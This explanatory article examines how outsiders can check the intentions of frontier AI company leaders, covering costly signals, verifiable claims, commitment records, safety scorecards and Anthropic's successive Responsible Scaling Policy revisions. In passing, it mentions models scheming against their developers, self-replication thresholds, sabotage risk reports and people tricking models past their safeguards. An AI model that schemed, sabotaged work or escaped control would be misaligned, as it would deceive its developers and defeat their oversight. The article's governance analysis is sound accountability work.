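# How outsiders can check the intentions of the people who run frontier AI companies

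## What it means to check a leader's intentions

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their leaders say they will put safety and the public good ahead of profit when the two conflict, and outsiders have to decide how far to believe them. Laws now cover part of what the companies do, but a small number of people still decide most of what to build and when to release it. Some of those people say they dislike this arrangement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News he was "deeply uncomfortable" with it (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). He also listed AI companies as a tier of risk, just after authoritarian governments, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

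Different outsiders see different things. The public sees only what companies and journalists publish. Customers can ask for terms in a contract, investors see financial papers and sometimes vote, and regulators can in some cases compel documents. Rival companies count as outsiders too, because a developer that cannot tell whether its competitors are taking precautions has a reason to skimp on its own. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that distrust also stands in the way of any agreement to slow down, because few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

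Outsiders cannot observe a leader's intentions, so they have to infer them from statements, acts and arrangements (who can dismiss whom, what a contract or a law requires). Courts are in the same position. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that intent in law has never been a simple report on someone's inner state; judges routinely infer or impute it. Company leaders also may not know their own intentions very well. Someone who has never had to choose between a safety promise and the company's survival can only guess what they would do.

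The arguments of autumn 2026 show how little public statements establish about a leader's intentions. Anthropic and OpenAI had issued increasingly dire warnings about their own technology, and Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The journalist Judd Legum, in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), found Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed, arguing in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the same leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote, and that researchers with no company ties are just as worried.

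Alexander's argument about timing is a good one, since a motive that did not yet exist cannot explain the early warnings. But his argument is about whether the leaders believe AI is dangerous, and Legum was asking whether they would give up revenue because of that belief, so both writers could be right.

### Some terms

A commitment here means a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, specific enough that an outsider could recognise a breach. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them.

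A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act with loyalty and care when managing someone else's affairs. The directors of an ordinary company owe such duties to the company and its stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. PBC status allows directors to put safety first in some cases but does not guarantee that they will.

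### Signals and constraints

In 2023 the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, why anyone should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied, as Analytics India Magazine recounts, and he added that the board could fire him and that this was important. He was declining to offer evidence about his character and pointing to an arrangement instead. (The board did dismiss him that November, and he was soon back; "The board did that," he remarked at Davos two months later, in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered.)

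An outsider may want to learn what leaders intend or to make their intentions matter less, and people often confuse these two aims. The first requires signals, which are acts or statements that carry information about leaders' intentions. The second requires constraints, which are arrangements that change what leaders can do, whatever they intend. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of states, draws much the same distinction between conveying information to an adversary and reshaping one's own choices.

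A single act can both constrain a leader and give evidence of his intentions. A founder who gives an independent body the power to dismiss him becomes easier to dismiss, and his choice to do so reveals something about him. If the body turns out to be unable to use that power, the act no longer constrains him and loses most of its value as evidence, because he gave up nothing.

In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of the most capable models and for government power to block the release of dangerous ones. He described Anthropic's legislative proposals, and the money it planned to spend supporting them, as first steps "to signal our seriousness". The essay and the money are both signals, since one is a statement and the other is a cost, but they do not yet constrain Anthropic. A law along these lines would bind Anthropic and its rivals,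 and outsiders would not need to determine whether Amodei had been serious.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists and political scientists use "cheap talk" for statements that speakers lose nothing by making. An insincere leader can make them as easily as a sincere one, so they do little to help outsiders tell the two apart. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice, which sincere leaders are willing to make more often than insincere ones. If both kinds of leader were equally willing, the act would not be evidence of sincerity, however large the sacrifice.

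Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The brief sorts costly signals into four kinds, using a scheme from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek distinguishes them by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the total cost depends on what the sender does later.

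| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | AI example, after CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the leader breaks the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever the leader does afterwards | A large investment in facilities for testing AI systems |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever the leader does | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
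| Reducible costs | Now, but the leader can recover some of it by keeping the promise | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek also ran experiments on how people respond to each kind. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. These results concern what audiences believe, which can be wrong. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may count costs differently from governments. A sum that looks like a sacrifice to a civil servant may matter little to a company that raises tens of billions of dollars.

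An invented example shows how much difference the cost can make. Suppose there are 200 leaders, 100 sincere and 100 insincere. An observer who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that the leader is sincere at 50%.

- Suppose 95 of the sincere leaders and 90 of the insincere ones would declare that safety comes first. Of the 185 who declare it, 95 are sincere, so hearing the declaration raises the observer's belief to 51%.
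- Suppose 40 of the sincere leaders and 5 of the insincere ones would perform some costly act, such as holding back a finished product. Of the 45 who do it, 40 are sincere, and belief rises to 89%.
- That leaves 60 sincere and 95 insincere leaders who do not perform the act. An observer who sees a leader decline should lower the estimate to 39%.

A missing sacrifice is only moderate evidence of bad faith, because most of the sincere leaders in the example also decline to make one. The most doubtful figure is the 5 insincere leaders who make the sacrifice. If insincere leaders learn that outsiders reward the sacrifice, and 30 of them make it, then it raises belief in a leader's sincerity to only 57%.

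### Real acts, and who else would have done them

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, early in 2025, the host asked Amodei what he would say to a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was all marketing. He cited the company's decision, shortly before OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared, to delay releasing the first version of its model, Claude, by roughly six months. He also cited years of research into the inner workings of models, which had no commercial value at first, and Anthropic's safety framework, which he described as the first of its kind.

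The delay is the strongest of these. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner had already used it as an example of an installment cost, since the company would go on absorbing the lost revenue whatever it did next. Amodei said it had "real commercial consequences". How much the delay shows about him depends on what he expected at the time, and few people foresaw how large the market for chatbots would be. If he didn't foresee it either, he made a smaller sacrifice than hindsight suggests. He also said that Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety properties, which might have led a cautious company with no special mission to wait too.

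The research is easier to check, because Anthropic published it. But it probably also helped the company recruit, which an insincere leader would value just as much. The safety framework is a case of tying hands, so its worth as a signal depends on how serious the consequences of breaking it would be. Amodei said the commitments had "held up pretty well". But Anthropic has since dropped its promise not to release potentially unsafe models in cases where someone else has already done so, as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records.

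A more recent candidate dates from April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a publication on AI governance, the company instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Anthropic gave up sales, but it also avoided blame for any attack carried out with the model and put its best product in front of valuable customers. Many insincere leaders would have found that appealing, so the decision should make an observer more confident that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but not nearly as confident as the 89% in the example.

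Patell and Guest give a more general reason for doubt. They examine how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and a worried rival must decide whether to attack before the state becomes too strong. Sunk costs do not help the rival tell which kind of state it faces, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being left alone and so will make any sacrifice a restrained one would. Similarly, a company leader who plans to abandon caution once the models are valuable enough has every reason to build trust in the meantime. The parallel is loose, since a government can punish a company later, while a dominant state might answer to nobody. But it suggests that sacrifices made early, before the models are that valuable, deserve less credit than they usually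 get.

Tying hands works better in the model, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Both kinds of state then make the promise and keep it, so the rival does not need to know which kind it faces. The promise constrains the state without revealing its intentions. For AI companies, making the penalty large enough is hard, because a loss of reputation that would deter a leader today may look trivial compared with the profits of a much more capable model.

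### From verifiable claims to Brundage's four conditions

Outsiders can also ask for proof that particular statements are true, which is a more modest request than proof of good intentions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that grew out of a workshop in April 2019, took this approach. By then, dozens of organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. The report compares the situation with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions far more than on the manufacturer's publicity.

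As a remedy, the report proposes verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague to qualify, but an outsider could investigate the claim that "an outside team tested this model for two weeks before release." To produce the evidence, the report recommends institutional measures such as third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared records of accidents. It also recommends software measures, such as audit trails that log how developers built a system, and hardware measures, such as precise measurement of the computing power a project used. The report acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and that a company can make only true claims and still have bad values.

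Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, worked on that report and later narrowed its question. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, asks what outsiders would need to know in order to conclude that a developer is not a significant danger to third parties. He gives four conditions, and outsiders should have high confidence in each:

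1. The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so poorly that thieves could.
2. What it says about evaluating and reducing risks is complete and accurate.
3. What it says about how people use its technology, and about the restrictions on that use, is complete and accurate.
4. It is not currently planning to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to act.

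Only the last of these is about intentions. The rest concern competence and candour, which outsiders can test more directly and which even a well-meaning leader may lack. "Complete" is the hardest word in the list to verify, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it reported much more easily than that it ran no others with worse results. Writing before the 2024 US election, Brundage thought that all pre-release testing so far had fallen well short of the standard. He also sees why companies resist, since the evidence that would reassure outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He cites arms control as a precedent, in which adversaries worked out how to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

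### Intentions that expire

Even if an outsider establishes that a leader is sincere, the leader may later change their mind or leave. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and they add a calculation for it to their model. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained actor has turned aggressive by the time it matters, *V* the harm to the observer if that happens, and *c* the cost of taking precautions now. Relying on the actor makes sense only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If the harm would be twenty times the cost of precautions, a chance above 5% justifies taking them, even though the original signal was honest.

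At a company, the change can happen without a change in anyone's character. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, notes that AI companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and that when one lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. A leader can give in to that pressure while believing, perhaps correctly, that the company would do even less good if it were weaker. Some revisions also aren't betrayals, because the original promises rested on mistaken guesses about the technology.

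Despite this objection, evidence about intentions still has some value, but it can go out of date. A sacrifice made in 2022 is evidence about the people who ran the company in 2022. Sacrifices that a leader has to keep making are more useful, because an outsider can notice when they stop. Constraints are better still, since they can stay in force after the person who accepted them leaves, provided that a successor cannot simply remove them.

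### Four questions for every mechanism

Charters, boards, whistleblower channels, outside audits and disclosure laws are all mechanisms for checking leaders, and the same four questions apply to each.

A mechanism that depends on what the company chooses to share can miss the information that matters. For example, of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, only the one on public reporting gave the public a way to verify what the companies had done, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

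A check is stronger if the people doing it can act on what they find. An auditor who finds a serious danger but can only write to the management has less power than a board committee that can stop a release. Such committees are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scores above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety.

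*Can someone override an oversight body?* An override is a procedure that lets someone else remove or reduce the body's powers without its consent. It may be in a clause that few people read, and it may matter only when the body tries to do something unwelcome.

Outsiders need a way to tell whether a check has failed. For example, a whistleblower line may receive no reports because nothing is wrong or because employees are afraid to use it. Unless someone outside the company can tell which, the lack of reports is not evidence of safety.

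## Recording a company's promises and scoring whether they were kept

AI companies make promises in safety frameworks, blog posts, testimony and pledges to governments, and they later revise many of them. To check whether a company kept its word, an outsider needs a commitment record, a table of promises filled in as the company makes them. Someone who starts recording only after an alleged breach may find that the page containing the promise has changed.

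Each entry begins with a dated copy of the page and the exact words of the promise, because a paraphrase tends to drop qualifications that matter in later disputes. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a dispute of this kind from February 2026. Critics thought OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", a claim readers could judge only because they had the text.

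The other fields are the trigger (the event that activates the promise), the promised act, the deadline, the revision clause (how the company may change or withdraw the promise), the verifier, and the consequence of a breach. The table below fills them in for two promises. In 2023 companies told the White House that they "commit generally" to several things, including "protecting children". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

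| Field | Protecting children (White House) | Publishing a safety framework (Seoul) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 for the first seven companies, later for others | 21 May 2024 for the first sixteen |
| Trigger | A model more powerful than the industry's best (July text) or the company's own best (September text) | None; the duty starts at signing |
| Promised act | Unclear | Publish the thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and the steps for staying below them |
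| Deadline | None | The summit in France, 10 February 2025 |
| Revision clause | Lapses once regulation covers the same issues | None for the deadline, though companies can rewrite their frameworks afterwards |
| Verifier | Nobody | Nobody in particular, but anyone can see whether a document exists |
| Consequence of a breach | None | None beyond bad publicity |

The promise about children hardly counts as a commitment, because no outsider could name an act that would clearly break it. The Seoul promise is precise about publication but not about what comes after it. Signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, but each company writes its own thresholds. This pledge therefore needs a separate entry for each company, with the details taken from its framework.

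Anyone recording promises also needs to check when each company made them. The current list of signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes some that officials added on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, so it does not show who had signed at the start.

An outsider should score a conditional promise as kept only after its condition has been met. If a company promises to pause when a model crosses some threshold, and no model has crossed it, the promise is untested.

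### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Fifteen companies made the eight White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen. It split the text of the commitments into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes, and 0 if the researchers found no such evidence. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

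The researchers collected each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, for which the researchers had to write their own criteria. To get credit for "empowering" a trust and safety team, for instance, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority, which only Google and Inflection did.

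OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 54% in the published version and 53% in the preprint. The worst results concerned the security of model weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need in order to run a model. There the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The published version also gives this average as 22.9% in one place. That cannot be right, because the other five companies met at most two of the three indicators, which caps the average at about 21%.)

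These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A zero for weight security could therefore mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it protects them well but doesn't disclose how. The researchers may also have missed evidence that a company did publish. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise made little sense for them.

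A score of 1 can also mislead. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Press reports did not count, so a journalist's proof of a breach would not have lowered a company's score.

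The study is more useful as a check on what companies say about themselves. Meta argued that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers gave neither company the point. Other self-assessments deserve the same treatment. For example, the progress report that OpenAI (2025) issued before the summit in France should be recorded as a claim, with OpenAI listed as the verifier.

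### Scorecards that disagree

AI Lab Watch, a site by Zach Stein-Perlman, lists companies' commitments on a separate page from its scorecard. The site advises companies to distinguish their plans from binding commitments. If a precaution would be burdensome and ineffective for a company acting alone, the site suggests that the company promise to take it on the condition that it gets assurance all its rivals will too, and explain what assurance would be enough.

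Stein-Perlman also sent several companies questions that their public documents left open, such as whether Anthropic felt bound by any promises outside its safety framework about releasing models. Only one person replied, in a personal capacity, and did not answer any of the questions. The companies had only about a week and Stein-Perlman did not press them, so their silence is weak evidence that they had something to hide. An Anthropic employee later supplied corrections, which raised the company's score on the site from 45 to 48 without any change in what Anthropic did.

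As of July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic a score of 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and Meta 5%. Risk assessment made up more than a quarter of the weight, and preventing models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers, made up another fifth. No company scored above 8% on preventing scheming. The weights reflect one person's view of which risks matter most, and the site has not been updated since September 2025.

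The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a more recent scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The indicators had no fixed weights. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

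The survey sometimes produces facts that a search of public documents would miss. For example, OpenAI said, when asked about notifying governments, that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' answers and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little about them. Some indicators have little to do with practices or transparency, since companies can gain credit for answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence.

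A company can get a good grade without keeping its promises. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which was the main news in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's framework got the highest grade of the nine, a B-, and reviewers judged it the most detailed.

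Trackers of the Seoul commitments have a narrower focus. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the February deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The original signatories that had not were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

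Such a list shows that a document exists, and other projects grade the contents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the current median. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, used 65 criteria in its 2025 ratings. Semafor reported that a company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it and 100% if the company had carried it out in exemplary fashion.

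| Scorecard | Evidence up to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google or Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | December 2024 | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% |
| SaferAI | 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| AI Safety Index | June 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ |

Meta's results vary the most. It met two thirds of the White House indicators, and SaferAI put it slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta in October 2024. AI Lab Watch gave Meta a quarter of Google DeepMind's score. The results differ partly because of their dates and partly because the projects measured different things. The White House study gave points for public reports and partnerships, while SaferAI rated a document that Meta had recently improved. AI Lab Watch gave the most weight to work against extreme risks and found little such work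 at Meta. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also change places depending on the scorecard, so readers can learn very little from a ranking without knowing which indicators produced it.

### Edits, hearsay and easy promises

In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted its White House commitments from its website. *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company still intended to honour them. If so, the promises had not changed, but anyone who had saved only a link to the page had lost the evidence. A record should therefore log the removal of a text separately from the withdrawal of a promise.

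Changes can also go unnoticed in a document that a company openly revises. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler was happy overall to see the update but wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Comparing the full texts is the reliable way to find such changes, because a company's own list may be incomplete. The Midas Project publishes the changes and violations it finds on a dashboard called Watchtower.

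Some promises are never written down. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed after a conversation with Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. Anthropic later said its Claude 3 models set new industry benchmarks. Some employees have reportedly said that staying behind the frontier was a strategy for a time but never an explicit commitment. A critic on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, an online discussion page, asked Anthropic to confirm publicly that its safety framework had replaced the old policy, or to clarify what the policy was.

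ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a campaign group's list of leaders' statements and their companies' actions, is less cautious. It presents "Anthropic will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities" as something Amodei says, next to the release of a later model that Anthropic described as outperforming its competitors. A fair record would name the person who heard the promise and mark it as hearsay. Hearsay can still be useful evidence of how leaders reassure investors, but it is a poor basis for alleging a breach when nobody can produce the words.

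Scorecards sometimes give companies credit for documents that show little about their conduct. Four companies in the AI Safety Index have no published safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they gained some credit for "signing" relevant commitments. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, signed the Seoul pledge, which required them to publish a framework, so credit for that signature rewards a promise they have failed to keep. Publishing a framework can mean nearly as little as signing a pledge. The draft that xAI released in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and a more complete version came six months after the deadline.

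Counting the share of promises kept also favours companies that promise little. A company that keeps eight of ten demanding promises scores 80%, while a rival that keeps its only promise, an easy one, scores 100%. Gallagher sees this danger in a document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy a California law. The document is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Similarly, the AI Safety Index lists Meta's framework as substantially implemented and OpenAI's as still in progress, although its reviewers gave OpenAI's framework the better grade.

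An outsider can reduce the problem by keeping two scores. One compares the company's promises with a fixed list of those a careful developer would make, and the other gives the share of its promises that it kept. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul pledge and so cannot break it, would do badly on the first score instead of appearing to have a clean record.

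## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier AI company. Its central promise was to stop training or releasing models if the company could not make them safe enough. Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. It had revised the policy three times before then and has revised it four times since. It kept a log of the changes, so outsiders can see how the promise changed from one version to the next.

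### The original promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the 2023 policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe, unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The promise was demanding because it covered training. A company that only delays a release can go on building stronger models, which its employees can use and thieves can steal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund took the wording to imply that Anthropic would pause if it believed the risks were unacceptably high.

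The promise depended on a scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level was a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, and a model needed the next set once it could do certain dangerous things. ASL-3, for instance, mainly dealt with models that could help people of modest means and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would test a model, judge whether it had crossed a threshold, and apply the matching safeguards before going further. The company promised to stop if it could not meet these standards, but it had described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the standards for the most dangerous models, ASL-4 and above, largely to be written later.

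Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic described these governance commitments as similar to those in the previous version. In a commitment record, the revision clause for the promise to pause would have shown that the company could change the promise at any time.

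### Three amendments before the rewrite

In October 2024, version 2.0 widened the exception from emergencies to ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would press the US government to regulate. The change came 16 months before version 3.0, and Anthropic left it out of the changelog's list of the most notable changes.

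In the same version, Anthropic replaced its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own with a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing, but would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses from its policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It deserves credit for volunteering this, since outsiders could hardly have discovered a three-day delay. But it dealt with two of the lapses by relaxing the rules, extending the interval between tests from three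 months to six and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company built models at the level below. The changelog inside the policy records the dropped promise, but the summary on the updates page mentions only its replacement, a looser promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards.

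On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which defines who Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Later that month, it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

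Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one by tricking the model into bypassing its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees were capable of stealing it. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether the argument or the approaching deadline prompted the change. Anyone who later checked whether Anthropic had met the standard would have used the narrower text.

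By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold. It had, however, published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for stronger models when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

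### Version 3.0

The new version was a complete rewrite. The main changes were as follows.

| Subject | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, subject to the exception | No general promise; delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
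| Security against state-level thieves | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Argument that the risks of automated research are under control | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
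| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Overall assessment of risk | Not required | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic weakened what it had promised to do about more capable models, without weakening any protection already in force. As Williams and Freund point out, the old policy started from strict safeguards, which the company could relax if rivals did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which the company will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

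In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must describe the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that explanation relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the trustees must both approve the report. The policy also requires outside review of some reports.

Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal, a real research problem, was to get better at finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. An earlier goal it met, launching a set of ambitious security projects, was much easier because the projects only had to begin.

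The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. In these promises, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
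- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these conditions requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because it expected to face this situation. The company also decides for itself whether any of the conditions holds, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know.

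### Four revisions in five months

Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the situations listed in the appendix. In April 2026 the company added that it remained free to pause at other times and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains the quoted phrase. An outsider could never show that a company had failed to strongly consider something, so this is not a commitment in the sense used here.

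Later that month, version 3.2 let the trustees request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Until version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had to give the unredacted reports to every employee with ordinary clearance. The new version required it to give them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. But it had earlier cited the wide internal readership as a safeguard, because employees could object if the public version left out too much.

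In May Anthropic had rewritten the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Under the new text, a model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which seems harder. But the weapons no longer have to be far more destructive than COVID-19, only comparable to it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. It is hard to say whether the revision made the policy stricter overall.

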